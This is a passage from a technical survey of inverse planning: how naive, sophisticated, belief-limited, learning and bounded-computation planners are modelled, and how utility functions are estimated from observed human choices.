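On the café map, the naive planner ends up with 5.5 instead of 10. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) asked how large such losses can get. They represented a task as a graph, where each node is a stage of progress and each edge is a step with a cost. A naive person has to get from the start to the goal. Present costs count b times as much as later ones, where b = 1/β, and there is no other discounting.

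The main example comes from the economist George Akerlof, who once had to post a package. Each day of delay carried a penalty of 1, because nobody could use the contents, and posting it took a one-off effort. If b = 2 and the effort has a penalty of 5, posting the package today feels like a penalty of 10. Posting it tomorrow feels like a penalty of only 6, which is 5 for the effort plus 1 for the extra day. The comparison is the same every morning, so he puts it off until the last possible day.

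The loss grows much faster if delay also makes the job harder. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the effort needed to finish rises by half each day. With b = 2, finishing tomorrow always seems to take 25% less effort than finishing today. After ten days, finishing takes 58 times the effort it would have taken at the start. Kleinberg and Oren prove that on a graph with n nodes, a naive planner's total effort is at most b^(n−2) times the minimum.

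They also show that such exponential losses require a structure they call a fan, which is a long chain of stages, each with its own way to the goal. Akerlof's problem has this structure, since he could post the package on any day. Removing some options can therefore help an inconsistent planner, but it never helps a consistent one.

For example, a student has three weeks to do two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and b = 2. She does nothing in the first week. In the second week, leaving both projects until the end seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 units, against 4 + 4/2 = 6 for doing one now, so she puts them off again. In the last week, passing would take 9 units of effort but the reward feels like only 16/2 = 8, so she drops out. If the first project were due by the end of the second week,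 she would finish the course.

Sophisticated planners never do this badly when they have to reach a goal. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that their total cost is at most b times the minimum, however large the graph. The proof works backwards from the goal, assuming at each stage that the bound holds at every later one. The planner picks the step with the lowest perceived cost, which is b times the cost of the step plus the true cost of what will follow. The true cost of this choice is no more than its perceived cost, which is no more than the perceived cost of the first step on the minimum-cost path. That step's perceived cost is at most b times the cost of the step plus b times the minimum cost of finishing from there, which adds up to b times the minimum total cost.

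When the task is to collect rewards, though, naivety is safer. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by half each day for ten days, and the person can take it only once. With b = 2, a sophisticated planner knows that they would take it on the ninth day rather than wait for the tenth. They would therefore take it on the eighth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so they take the prize at the start, when it is worth 1. A naive planner keeps intending to wait until the end but takes the prize one day early, when it is worth 38 instead of the final 58. Kleinberg and colleagues show that naive planners always collect at least 1/b of the best total, while sophisticated ones may collect an exponentially small share.

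People can also be partly naive, knowing they are biased but thinking their b is b′. Kleinberg and colleagues find that people who overestimate their bias incur at most b′ times the minimum cost of reaching a goal, whereas people who underestimate it even slightly can do as badly as naive planners in the worst case. In *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017), planners who foresee their present bias but not their tendency to let past costs influence later decisions can incur exponentially large costs and then give up.

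These are worst cases, and most everyday tasks are not long fans. But they matter for inference, because if we assume that someone who posted the package on the last day is a consistent planner, we have to conclude that they care little about its contents. We may also be unable to tell from behaviour which kind of planner a person is. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models someone who stubbornly underestimates their present bias and attributes its effects to other causes. In many stable situations this person comes to predict their own behaviour well, so existing tests can wrongly classify them as sophisticated.

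### False beliefs about the world

Naive planners are wrong about themselves. People can also be wrong about the world, for example by walking to a café that has closed. To model this, Evans and colleagues give the planner a belief distribution p(s), the probability that the person assigns to each possible state. When the person observes something, o, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

p(s|o) ∝ p(s) P(o|s)

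States that made the observation likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The value of an action is then its average over the states that the person considers possible:

Q_d(p,o,a) = Σₛ p(s|o) [ U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E Q_{d+1}(p(·|o), o′, a′) ]

The expectation E averages over where the action leads, what the person will observe there (o′) and what they expect to do next (a′). As before, naive and sophisticated planners differ in the a′ they expect. The person plans using these beliefs, but what actually happens depends on the real world.

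Suppose a planner who does not discount can see the café's windows from the corner. The windows are dark 20% of the time when the café is open and 90% of the time when it is closed. Today the café is closed, the windows are dark, and walking to a closed café yields 0. Someone who was 90% sure that the café was open is now 67% sure. Walking on is worth 6.7 to them, more than the 5.5 from donuts, so they go to the closed café. Someone who was only 80% sure is now 47% sure and buys the donuts, despite having the same utilities and seeing the same windows. A modeller who assumes that both knew the café was closed would conclude that the first person dislikes donuts or chose at random.

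This kind of model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The usual way to solve one is to treat the belief as the state. Observations move the person from one belief to another, and a Bellman equation gives the value of each belief. Information then has value without appearing in the utility function. From home, the person who is 80% sure values the side street at 8 and the main street at 8.27, because the main street lets them check the windows and switch to donuts. For the person who is 90% sure, both routes are worth 9, since dark windows wouldn't change their mind.

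Beliefs are harder to handle than states because even two possible states allow infinitely many beliefs. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, approximate the belief with a simple distribution and train one neural network to plan for a range of settings of the agent's beliefs and utilities. They then look for the settings that make the observed actions most likely. They tested the method on a virtual task in which an agent with a noisy sense of its own motion chases a "firefly" that is visible only briefly. The method recovered the settings of simulated agents about as accurately as the limited data allowed. As Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge, finding the settings that best fit a real animal's actions wouldn't prove that the animal plans this way.

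Adding beliefs gives the modeller more ways to explain the same behaviour. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, a person takes a long route to the vegetarian café, and a noodle shop on the map is closed. The person may be a sophisticated planner avoiding the donut store, or they may like noodles best and not know that the shop is closed. A high utility for noodles fits the walk best if the person probably believed the shop was open. But if they knew it was closed, the modeller can't tell from the walk how much they like noodles.

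### False beliefs about what actions do

Someone may know exactly where they are and still be wrong about what their actions will do. A person who thinks the side street is the shorter route will take it even if donuts don't tempt them. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models such errors by replacing the true transition probabilities in the soft-Q planner, P, with the person's believed version, P̂. Unlike the beliefs about the café, P̂ doesn't change with experience. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a machine and still find it unintuitive.

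P̂ can only be inferred from the actions a person chooses, since where those actions lead isn't what the person expected. Reddy and colleagues first watch the person do tasks with known utilities and find the P̂ that makes their actions most likely. They then use this P̂ to infer what the person wants in new tasks. The method needs several known tasks with different targets, because if the target is always the same, the belief that every action leads straight to it fits anything the person does. It also helps to assume that people expect outcomes that are possible in reality, and are mistaken only about which action produces them.

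In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues scrambled the direction buttons without telling the simulated user. A standard method failed to infer the user's utilities when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used the estimated P̂. They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and a slower version of the game's physics explained their actions better than the real one. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that inferred where each player was trying to go next and chose a control to get them there. Players landed successfully much more often with its help.

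This is only partial evidence that the players had false beliefs. The assistant also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. The modelled beliefs were also simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in tasks with continuous motion.

### People who are still learning

All the planners above know their own utilities, but someone new in town may not know whether they like the café. Giles and Chan model a learner who keeps an estimate of Q for each action in each state. The learner always chooses by softmax, and all the estimates start at zero, so the first choices are random. After each outing, the learner moves the estimates for the actions they took towards what followed, by smaller amounts as they gain experience.

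Preferences can be easier to infer from someone who is still learning how the environment works than from someone who already knows. In an example from Giles and Chan, two buttons each give either an apple or a banana. If both buttons give each fruit half the time, a planner who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so an observer can't infer which fruit they like from their choices. A learner who doesn't know the odds and happens to get a banana is more likely to press the same button again if they like bananas, and to switch if they don't. An observer who sees both the choices and the fruit can use this reaction to infer the learner's preference.

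Giles and Chan tested this with simulated agents on a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate utility functions. Learners revealed more about their utility functions than fixed softmax planners did at α = 2, but less at α = 10. In another test, four utility functions led a fixed planner to identical choices, so no amount of data could distinguish them. At α = 5, a learner's changing choices were enough to identify the right one.

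The observer benefits from this only if it knows that the person is learning. When Giles and Chan treated learners on the grid as fixed planners, the probability of the correct utility function ended barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 outings. The earliest outings were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. Assuming a slightly wrong learning rule usually did much less harm. Giles and Chan ran no experiments with people, though, and their learner can find out about an option only by trying it, whereas real people also read menus and ask friends.

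In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can be sure of learning about an agent's preferences without knowing the agent's exact learning rule. The observer sees the agent's actions but not the utilities the agent receives. They compare two assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that the learner has "no regret", meaning the average utility they lose per step by not following the best policy shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which action is best in each state, but in general nothing more. For example, someone who always walks past the donuts has no regret whether the donuts are worthless or exactly as good as the café.

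The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses by softmax, with a known α, and that their estimates of Q approach the true values. An observer can then use the log-odds formula to recover Q values from the learner's choice frequencies, up to a constant in each state. This works because the learner makes mistakes, and how often they take a worse option shows how much worse it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero in states that the learner keeps visiting. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that an observer could also come to predict the learner's eventual choice probabilities at a guaranteed rate. They also point out that the learner in this model eventually gets every value exactly right, unlike people with limited time and memory.

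## How are limits on a person's computation built into the planner?

A softmax planner makes mistakes, but the model places no limit on its computation. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a perfect softmax chooser needs the exact value of every action, because those values set the probability of each mistake. The planner solves the whole problem before it chooses, and its mistakes are mostly ones that lose little value. A person who can't think everything through can make very bad mistakes if the losses come from something they didn't consider.

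Suppose the café is three steps past the corner instead of one, and a person at the corner thinks only three actions ahead. They can eat donuts now or walk three steps, but they can't see far enough ahead to include a meal at the café. So they eat the donuts, even if the café is worth 1,000. A softmax planner with α = 1 and γ = 1 would almost never stop for donuts at that value.

### Planning depth

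The planning depth h is the number of steps whose utilities the planner adds up explicitly. For a course of action that starts in state s₀, the sum is the h-step return:

G_h = U(s₀,a₀) + γ U(s₁,a₁) + … + γ^(h−1) U(s_{h−1},a_{h−1})

A short horizon resembles heavy discounting, but no discount factor reproduces it. With h = 3 and γ = 1, the person at the corner ignores a café worth 1,000 three steps away. An exponential discounter does that only if γ is below 0.18. But the same person would walk two steps to a café worth 5.6 rather than eat donuts worth 5.5, and a discounter does that only if γ is above 0.99. The proof that Kim and colleagues give of the general point is very short. The weights in the h-step return are zero from step h onwards, while the powers of a discount factor never reach zero. (Hyperbolic weights never reach zero either.)

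Limited depth can also make people change their minds. On the original map, a planner with h = 3 leaves home for the donuts because the café is one action too far away for it to consider. Halfway along the main street, the café comes within range, and the planner walks past the donuts to reach it. The naive hyperbolic planner switches the other way, setting out for the café but stopping for donuts.

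People probably give some value to what lies beyond their horizon, so most depth-limited models add a rough estimate of it, γ^h V̂(s_h), where V̂ might come from experience. This makes depth harder to interpret, because choices then depend on the estimate as well as the depth. At the corner of the original map, a planner with h = 1 compares 5.5 from donuts with V̂(café). It walks on if the estimate is 10 and stops if the estimate is 4. A short horizon leads to worse choices only if the estimates are inaccurate. With perfect estimates, a planner that looks one step ahead would choose as well as one that looks a hundred steps ahead, because the Bellman equation gives the best action from one step of lookahead.

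### A depth that varies with the situation

Independent evidence shows that people's planning depth changes. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people plan less deeply, and in which the prospect of a large loss stopped people from exploring what came after it. Their model, from November 2026, infers a utility function together with a planning depth for each state.

It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a classifier learns to tell a person's choices from simulated ones while the simulated planner learns to fool it. Training goes as follows:

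1. For each depth on a short list, one neural network learns a policy π_h by pursuing the current utility function. It learns from the utilities of the next h steps and relies on a second network's estimate for anything later.
2. The classifier compares the person's choices with those of an equal mixture of the policies, π_mix. It gives a choice the probability exp(U(s,a)) / [exp(U(s,a)) + π_mix(a|s)] of being the person's, and training adjusts U to make these judgements more accurate.
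3. The first two steps repeat thousands of times. All the depths share one utility function.
4. With the policies and utilities now fixed, another network learns how much weight p(h|s) each depth should get in each state. It looks for the weights that make the person's choices most likely under π(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) π_h(a|s).

The data come from two computer games. In one, 52 people steered a figure across busy roads within 30 seconds, and the list of depths was 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, with depths of 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant and tested it on rounds left out of the training. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly.

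| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard planner with unlimited depth | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| A single limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, same weights throughout a round | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, weights vary with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying the policy, with no utility function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting the depth vary from state to state within a round accounted for about a third of the improvement over the standard planner in the crossing game and about half on the highway. But the depth model still predicts actions less well than a plain copy of the policy does. On the highway it does worse than always guessing that the driver will do nothing, which is right 79.4% of the time. When the models play the highway game by themselves, however, the depth model does slightly better than the copy, with an average error of 0.12 rather than 0.14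 in the share of rounds in which a player overtakes every car.

The inferred depths do seem to have something to do with foresight. On the highway, policies with greater depth braked more and accelerated less. In simulated drives they crashed about 78% of the time at a depth of 24 steps, against 87% at 12. (The participants crashed in 72% of their rounds.)

The links with personality are weaker. In the crossing game, more anxious participants' depths varied less between states (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). This correlation weakens to −0.225 (p = 0.108) after controlling for score, and it disappears if the network that assigns the depths is trained for less time. Also controlling for score, the correlation between motor impulsivity, a questionnaire measure of acting without thinking, and how much a participant's depth changed near other vehicles was +0.423 on the highway (p = 0.003) and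 −0.245 in the crossing game (p = 0.080).

Kim and colleagues reconcile the opposite signs by noting that participants in general planned further ahead near cars on the highway and less far ahead near cars when crossing. More impulsive people would then be making the usual adjustment more strongly. That may be right, but the highway measure was barely consistent between training runs of the same model, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.28. I would want a replication before using these planning depths to describe anyone's character.

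Limiting the planner's depth changed the utilities little. They correlated with the standard planner's utilities at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, which is close to the agreement between two runs of the same method. The utilities depend on the fixed penalties for collisions that the policies received during training as well as on behaviour. Kim and colleagues treat the result as a description of each participant within one game, and do not claim to have found a true utility function that would carry over to another environment.

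### Searching, acting and searching again

A planner with limited depth, as described so far, thinks afresh at every step. People often make part of a plan, carry it out and only then think about what to do next. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a planner that works this way:

1. If the current plan has an action for the present state, the planner takes it without further thought.
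2. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, the planner draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops. With the settings in the main experiments, the average is 38.
3. It then searches using a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. Each state gets a score f(s), the cost of reaching it plus a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The planner examines state s next with probability proportional to exp(−α f(s)), so promising states usually come first.
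4. When the budget is used up, the planner adds the path to the last state it selected to its plan, and goes back to the first step.

Step 3 uses softmax again, but here the randomness affects which possibilities the planner considers. Once it has a plan, it follows the plan exactly.

This makes it possible to infer a goal from a plan that fails. In one of the test mazes, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent picks up a nearby key and uses it on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem. But it needed to collect two more keys first, and now it is stuck. A planner with unlimited search would never do this if it wanted the blue gem, but it is a natural mistake for a planner with a small search budget. The observer rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door that leads to it, and settles on the blue one when the agent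 opens the first door. Some older methods for recognising plans can't handle this case, because they assume that the goal always remains achievable.

The inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan the agent might have made to reach it. Whenever the agent moves, the method extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move. If too few guesses carry most of the weight, it drops unlikely ones and copies likely ones. It doesn't have to compute the best policy for every possible goal in advance. In the gem mazes, it needed about 3 seconds of preparation, while a softmax method took 55 minutes and still failed to compute a usable policy.

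Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the softmax method an unfair advantage by giving it in advance the states the agent would visit. In a task with 20 possible attacks on a computer network, the softmax method then ranked the true goal first every time by the halfway point, while the search method did so 87% of the time. But the softmax method gave the true goal an average probability of only 24%, against 87% for the search method. The softmax method treats every step as a separate random event, so a single step is weak evidence. The search method assumes that several steps follow from one plan, so a few of them are enough to identify the plan. The search method's confidence is justified only if people plan this way, and many of the test paths came from the planner that the method assumes.

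Tests with real people were small. Five people produced 30 paths each in two of the tasks. Three quarters of the way through a path, the search method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in a task about stacking lettered blocks to spell words. Another eight people watched recorded paths and judged what the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the search method and 0.51 with the softmax method's. When an agent turned back to fetch a second key, people concluded that it wanted the blue gem. The softmax method kept favouring the yellow one, because under softmax noise an agent may well undo its own steps for no reason.

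The method can go wrong if the agent's quick estimate of distance differs from the assumed one. In the block task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated agents judged their progress by counting the missing parts of the goal. The method also chooses among a short list of goals. It may find that someone wants the blue gem, but the experiments don't show how much they want it or how much effort they would think it was worth.

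### A hidden budget for each person

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the distribution of search budgets in advance. Some people think for longer than others, and the same person may think harder about some decisions. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, 2023) instead infer the budget from the observed choices.

One example is a maze in which an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one. If the orange star is easy to find, the agent goes to it. In a second maze, the path to the orange star is no longer than before, but finding it takes more search, and the agent settles for the blue star. Softmax can't explain the difference, because the values of the two options are the same in both mazes.

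In their model, person i draws a budget b from a distribution p_i(b) before each decision and then runs a search algorithm for b steps. The probability of an action is

π(a|s) = Σ_b p_i(b) π_b(a|s)

where π_b is the policy that results from stopping the search after b steps. The modeller looks for the utilities and budget distributions that make the observed choices most likely. This might seem to require a separate search for every possible budget. But many search algorithms can be stopped at any moment and still give an answer, so a run of 20 steps produces the answers for all the shorter budgets along the way.

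Jacob and colleagues tried this on three kinds of data, and only the first involved inferring how much an agent wanted different outcomes.

The route data came from simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a simple formula to estimate the value of the places they could see. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of their next moves, against 20% for a softmax model. Since the data came from exactly the planner that the method assumes, this was the easiest possible test. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred utilities of the exits, which suggests that the budgets were easier to recover than the utilities. (Some of the errors must also come from randomness in the agents' own choices.)

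The language data came from 948 games between real people. A speaker saw three colours and described one of them, and a listener had to guess which. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with no budget calls a purple patch "purple", while one who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" if another patch on the screen is also purple. According to the inferred budgets, the least successful pairs spoke literally and better pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. But the method barely improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant. Its accuracy was 84.0% with budgets that depended on the players' skill, compared with 83.9% for a softmax version and 83.3% for a model with no reasoning about the other player. With budgets that depended on how similar the colours were, it was slightly less accurate than either of those alternatives.

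For chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game, as one would expect. The gain in prediction was again small. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best existing approach, which varies how much the search explores.

The chess budgets also assume that players of every strength judge positions equally well, because Jacob and colleagues first trained one network to evaluate positions and then used it for all players. Stronger players probably judge positions better as well as examining more of them. The model cannot represent better judgement, so it may count some of it as extra search. Planning depth raises the same difficulty, because a good estimate of the future can substitute for looking further ahead.

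### Planning with a simplified picture

People can also save effort by ignoring some objects when they plan. A driver about to overtake has to think about the car in front and the car in the next lane, but can ignore one parked by the roadside. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a planner that first chooses which objects to notice and then plans perfectly, as if the other objects didn't exist.

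If C is the set of objects the planner notices and π_C is the best policy for a world that contains only those objects, the planner chooses C with probability proportional to

exp( V(s,π_C) − |C| + H(s,C) )

Piece by piece:

- V(s,π_C) is how well the simplified plan would turn out in the real world, with all the objects present.
- |C| is the number of objects noticed, so each one costs 1 unit of utility.
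- H(s,C) represents the person's habits of attention. It adds a fixed weight for each noticed object of a given kind, which is negative for things the person tends to overlook.

The planner keeps the same picture until the end of the journey.

In a small grid world, drivers gain 100 units for reaching their destination, and lose 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. A car driving on ice has a 40% chance of sliding sideways. A driver from a warm place might have a habit of overlooking ice, represented by a weight of −10. This driver is more likely to notice a single patch than to overlook it only if noticing it would improve the journey by more than 11 units, which is 10 to overcome the habit plus 1 for the effort. In one scene, the driver goes straight over a first patch and steers around a second, more dangerous one. With a weight of −100, the driver goes over both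 and risks hitting the parked cars.

To infer the weights, Banerjee and colleagues calculate how likely the observed actions would be for each possible set of noticed objects, then average over the sets. Using 125 journeys from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but did less well with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that nearly all drivers notice them whatever their habits, so their driving is weak evidence about the habit.

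They then asked whether a standard planner could imitate an inattentive driver, given a suitable utility function. They used the true utilities plus bonuses for driving on ice, with the best-fitting discount factor and noise levels. The inattentive driver used two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted planner mostly used the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to arrive. This shows that adjusting the utilities can't always compensate for a wrong planner, although Banerjee and colleagues chose the scene to demonstrate this and allowed only two kinds of bonus. A utility function with a free parameter for every state and action might have fitted better.

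The largest test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues added 215 simulated drivers to these scenes, while the other cars followed their recorded paths. Each simulated driver noticed only one other vehicle at a time, and their habits of attention differed. The method recovered these habits from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. It therefore works in realistic traffic if drivers are like the model, but nobody has yet used it to measure a human driver's attention.

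This planner needs V(s,π_C) to decide what to notice, and computing that value requires taking the whole scene into account. Taken literally, the planner does more computation than one that notices everything. The model makes more sense as a description of where a driver's attention ends up, perhaps after years of practice, than as an account of how the driver saves effort in the moment.

### Which of these methods infer utilities?

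| Design | What the modeller infers | What the modeller supplies | Choices by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-dependent depth | Utilities, and a depth for each state | A list of depths, and the utility of some outcomes | 99 players of two games |
| Search and action | Which goal on a list the person has, and their partial plan | The search method and its typical budget | 5 people in a pilot |
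| Hidden budget, mazes | Utilities of five exits, and budgets | The search method | None |
| Hidden budget, language and chess | Budgets | The aim of the game | Thousands of games |
| Limited attention | Habits of attention | The utilities | None |

Rawat and Rust note that chess programs now beat every human player, so people evidently aren't perfect optimisers even when they know exactly what they want. These four designs mostly support their August 2026 judgement that little work yet infers the utilities of imperfect optimisers. Much work infers limits when the utilities are known, or picks out a goal when the limits are known. Only the state-dependent depth model infers both from the actions of real people, and its inventors don't claim that the utilities it infers are the true ones.

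Rawat and Rust themselves describe at least one other exception. In 2020 Hoiles and colleagues modelled people who lose utility by gathering information and decide how closely to look before they choose. Their method tests whether a set of choices fits any such person, and if so it recovers both the utilities of the options and the utility lost by gathering information. They applied it to comments on YouTube.

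Rawat and Rust also consider it an open problem to tell whether someone chooses badly because they can't optimise or because they have false beliefs. In the attention model, a driver who overlooks a patch of ice plans exactly like one who is convinced that the road is dry, so an observer can't tell them apart from a single journey. Raising the stakes might reveal the difference. If a car is parked next to the ice, the inattentive driver is more likely to notice the patch, while the driver with the false belief drives as before.

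Another option is to vary the limit while keeping the preferences fixed. Kim and colleagues propose putting the same participant under different amounts of time pressure and checking whether the inferred depth changes accordingly. The chess data come close to this experiment, since all the players presumably want to win and the inferred budgets are larger in slower games. But players usually choose whether to play fast or slow games, and those who like slow games may think more regardless of the time limit.

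## How is a utility function computed from observed choices?

A planner gives the probability that a particular kind of person would make the choices on record. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability that the person is of that kind. Evans and colleagues apply the rule to whole agents. Each candidate θ specifies a utility function, a belief about the world, a type (undiscounted, naive or sophisticated), an impatience k and a precision α. For actions a₀, a₁, … taken in states s₀, s₁, …,

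P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × Πₜ π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

The prior P(θ) is the probability the modeller assigned to the candidate utility function before seeing any choices. The product is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that utility function would have made all the observed choices. Dividing by the total over all candidates makes the results add up to 1.

### Three candidates at the corner

Suppose there are only three candidates, equally probable at first and all with α = 1. The first doesn't discount and has the usual utilities of 5.5 for donuts and 10 for the café. The second doesn't discount either, but has the utilities swapped. The third has the same utilities as the first but is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, so at the corner the donuts are worth 5.5 to them and the café only 5.

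The person buys a donut at the corner. On another day, they order a meal in advance and can't change the order later. A donut would arrive after 10 steps and the café's food after 11, and they choose the café's food. Under the hyperbolic candidate, the donut is worth 5.5/11 = 0.50 and the café's food is worth 10/12 = 0.83.

| Candidate | Chance of buying the donut | Probability after the donut | Chance of ordering from the café | Probability after both |
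|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, prefers the café | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.989 | 0.028 |
| Undiscounted, prefers donuts | 0.989 | 0.610 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Naive hyperbolic, prefers the café | 0.622 | 0.384 | 0.583 | 0.943 |

Choosing the donut lowers the probability that the person prefers the café from 0.67 to 0.39, counting only the choice at the corner. Including the earlier choice of the main street, which the donut-lover is the most likely to make, would lower it to 0.27. The advance order then raises the probability from 0.39 to 0.97, because each undiscounted candidate explains one of the choices well and the other very badly.

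The 0.97 depends heavily on the list of candidates. Suppose the list also includes someone who doesn't discount and slightly prefers donuts, with a utility of 10.5 for the donut and 10 for the café. This person buys the donut at the corner 62% of the time, exactly as often as the hyperbolic discounter, so the two can't be distinguished by observing more choices there. If all four candidates are equally probable at the start, the probability that the person prefers the café is only 0.60 after observing both the donut purchase and the advance order.

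More advance orders would distinguish the slight donut-lover from the hyperbolic discounter, because the first orders donuts 62% of the time at any delay and the second only 42% at this delay. Choices at different delays can therefore distinguish a bias from a preference when choices at the same delay can't. If the person is the hyperbolic discounter, it takes about 35 advance orders on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the slight donut-lover.

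Distance can play the same role as an advance order. Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks by one person, two ending at a donut store and one at the vegetarian café. The model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and this probability rose when the prior made very noisy choices less probable. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

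### Checking every candidate, or a sample of them

Evans and colleagues compute their answers by exact enumeration. They divide the range of each unknown into a grid of values, run the planner for every combination and apply Bayes' rule as above. The result shows which combinations fit, as well as the best value of each unknown. For the person who takes the long way round to the café, the combinations that fit pair a higher utility for the café with a higher k.

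The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Trying ten values for each of five unknowns requires 100,000 runs of the planner. If each square of a 5-by-5 grid had its own utility, it would require 10²⁵ runs.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the grid by wandering among the candidates and spending more time on the probable ones. The simplest version works like this:

1. Start with any candidate, run its planner and multiply its prior by its likelihood to get a score.
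2. Change the candidate slightly at random and compute the new score.
3. Move to the new candidate if its score is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, recording the current candidate each time.

In the three-candidate example, after the donut, a proposed move from the donut-lover to the hyperbolic discounter would succeed 0.622/0.989, or 63%, of the time. In the long run, each candidate's share of the record approaches its probability. Ramachandran and Amir used this approach in Bayesian IRL. It gives the modeller a range of plausible utility functions without requiring them to know in advance which ones are plausible.

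Ng and Russell's older maximum-margin method picks the utility function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that this amounts to finding the single most probable utility function under a prior that favours utilities of zero in most states, as Rawat and Rust explain.

Sampling still runs the planner at every step, and successive candidates are so similar that many steps add little information. Rawat and Rust describe two econometric methods from 2009, one by Imai and colleagues and one by Norets, that improve the Q values gradually during sampling instead of solving for them again at every step.

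### The nested fixed point method

A modeller who wants a single estimate can choose the θ that maximises the log-likelihood, L(θ) = Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ). Rust's nested fixed point method does this with two loops. The outer loop adjusts θ to increase the likelihood, and for each θ the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation from scratch to get the choice probabilities. The resulting estimate makes full use of the data, and its margins of error can be calculated with standard statistical theory.

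In 2012, Su and Judd proposed removing the inner loop by treating the values as extra unknowns. The optimiser then searches over utilities and values together, and the Bellman equation has to hold only at the end. Su and Judd reported a large speed-up, which Rawat and Rust attribute to a slow inner loop in the method used for comparison. With a better inner loop, that method takes about as long as Su and Judd's.

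### The Hotz–Miller shortcut

In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed a method that relies on the fact that the data already contain the person's policy. The modeller estimates π̂(a|s), the share of visits to state s on which the person took action a, and then computes the value of continuing to behave that way. For a soft-Q planner this is

V(s) = Σₐ π̂(a|s) [ U(s,a) − (1/α) log π̂(a|s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

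The logarithm is the entropy bonus, or equivalently the average hidden shock of the chosen action. The equation contains no maximum or log-sum-exp, so V is linear in the unknown utilities.

Take the person who passes the corner on eleven days, walks on ten times and stops once. With α = 1 and γ = 1, the value of arriving at the corner is

V(corner) = (10/11) U(café, eat) + (1/11) U(corner, eat) + 0.305

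whatever the two utilities are. The modeller has found the value of a future choice without simulating how the person makes it.

To apply this method to a larger problem, the modeller can assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, U(s,a) = Σⱼ θⱼ fⱼ(s,a), such as the length of a step or whether the person eats a donut. The modeller then solves one system of linear equations for each feature and one more for the logarithms. After that, finding the weights is no harder than fitting a one-off choice model.

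However, errors in the observed frequencies carry over into the values. If the person never stopped for donuts in the data, π̂ is 0 and its logarithm is infinite, so the modeller has to smooth the frequencies first. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira remedied these errors by using the estimated utilities to compute better choice probabilities, estimating the utilities again and repeating. Rawat and Rust report that if this process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point method applied to the same choices, with fewer runs of the planner.

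### Matching feature counts

The maximum causal entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features. It repeats three steps:

1. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights.
2. A forward pass works out how often the simulated planner would reach each state and take each action. This gives the predicted total of each feature, discounted by γ.
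3. Each weight θⱼ moves in proportion to the observed total of feature j minus the predicted total.

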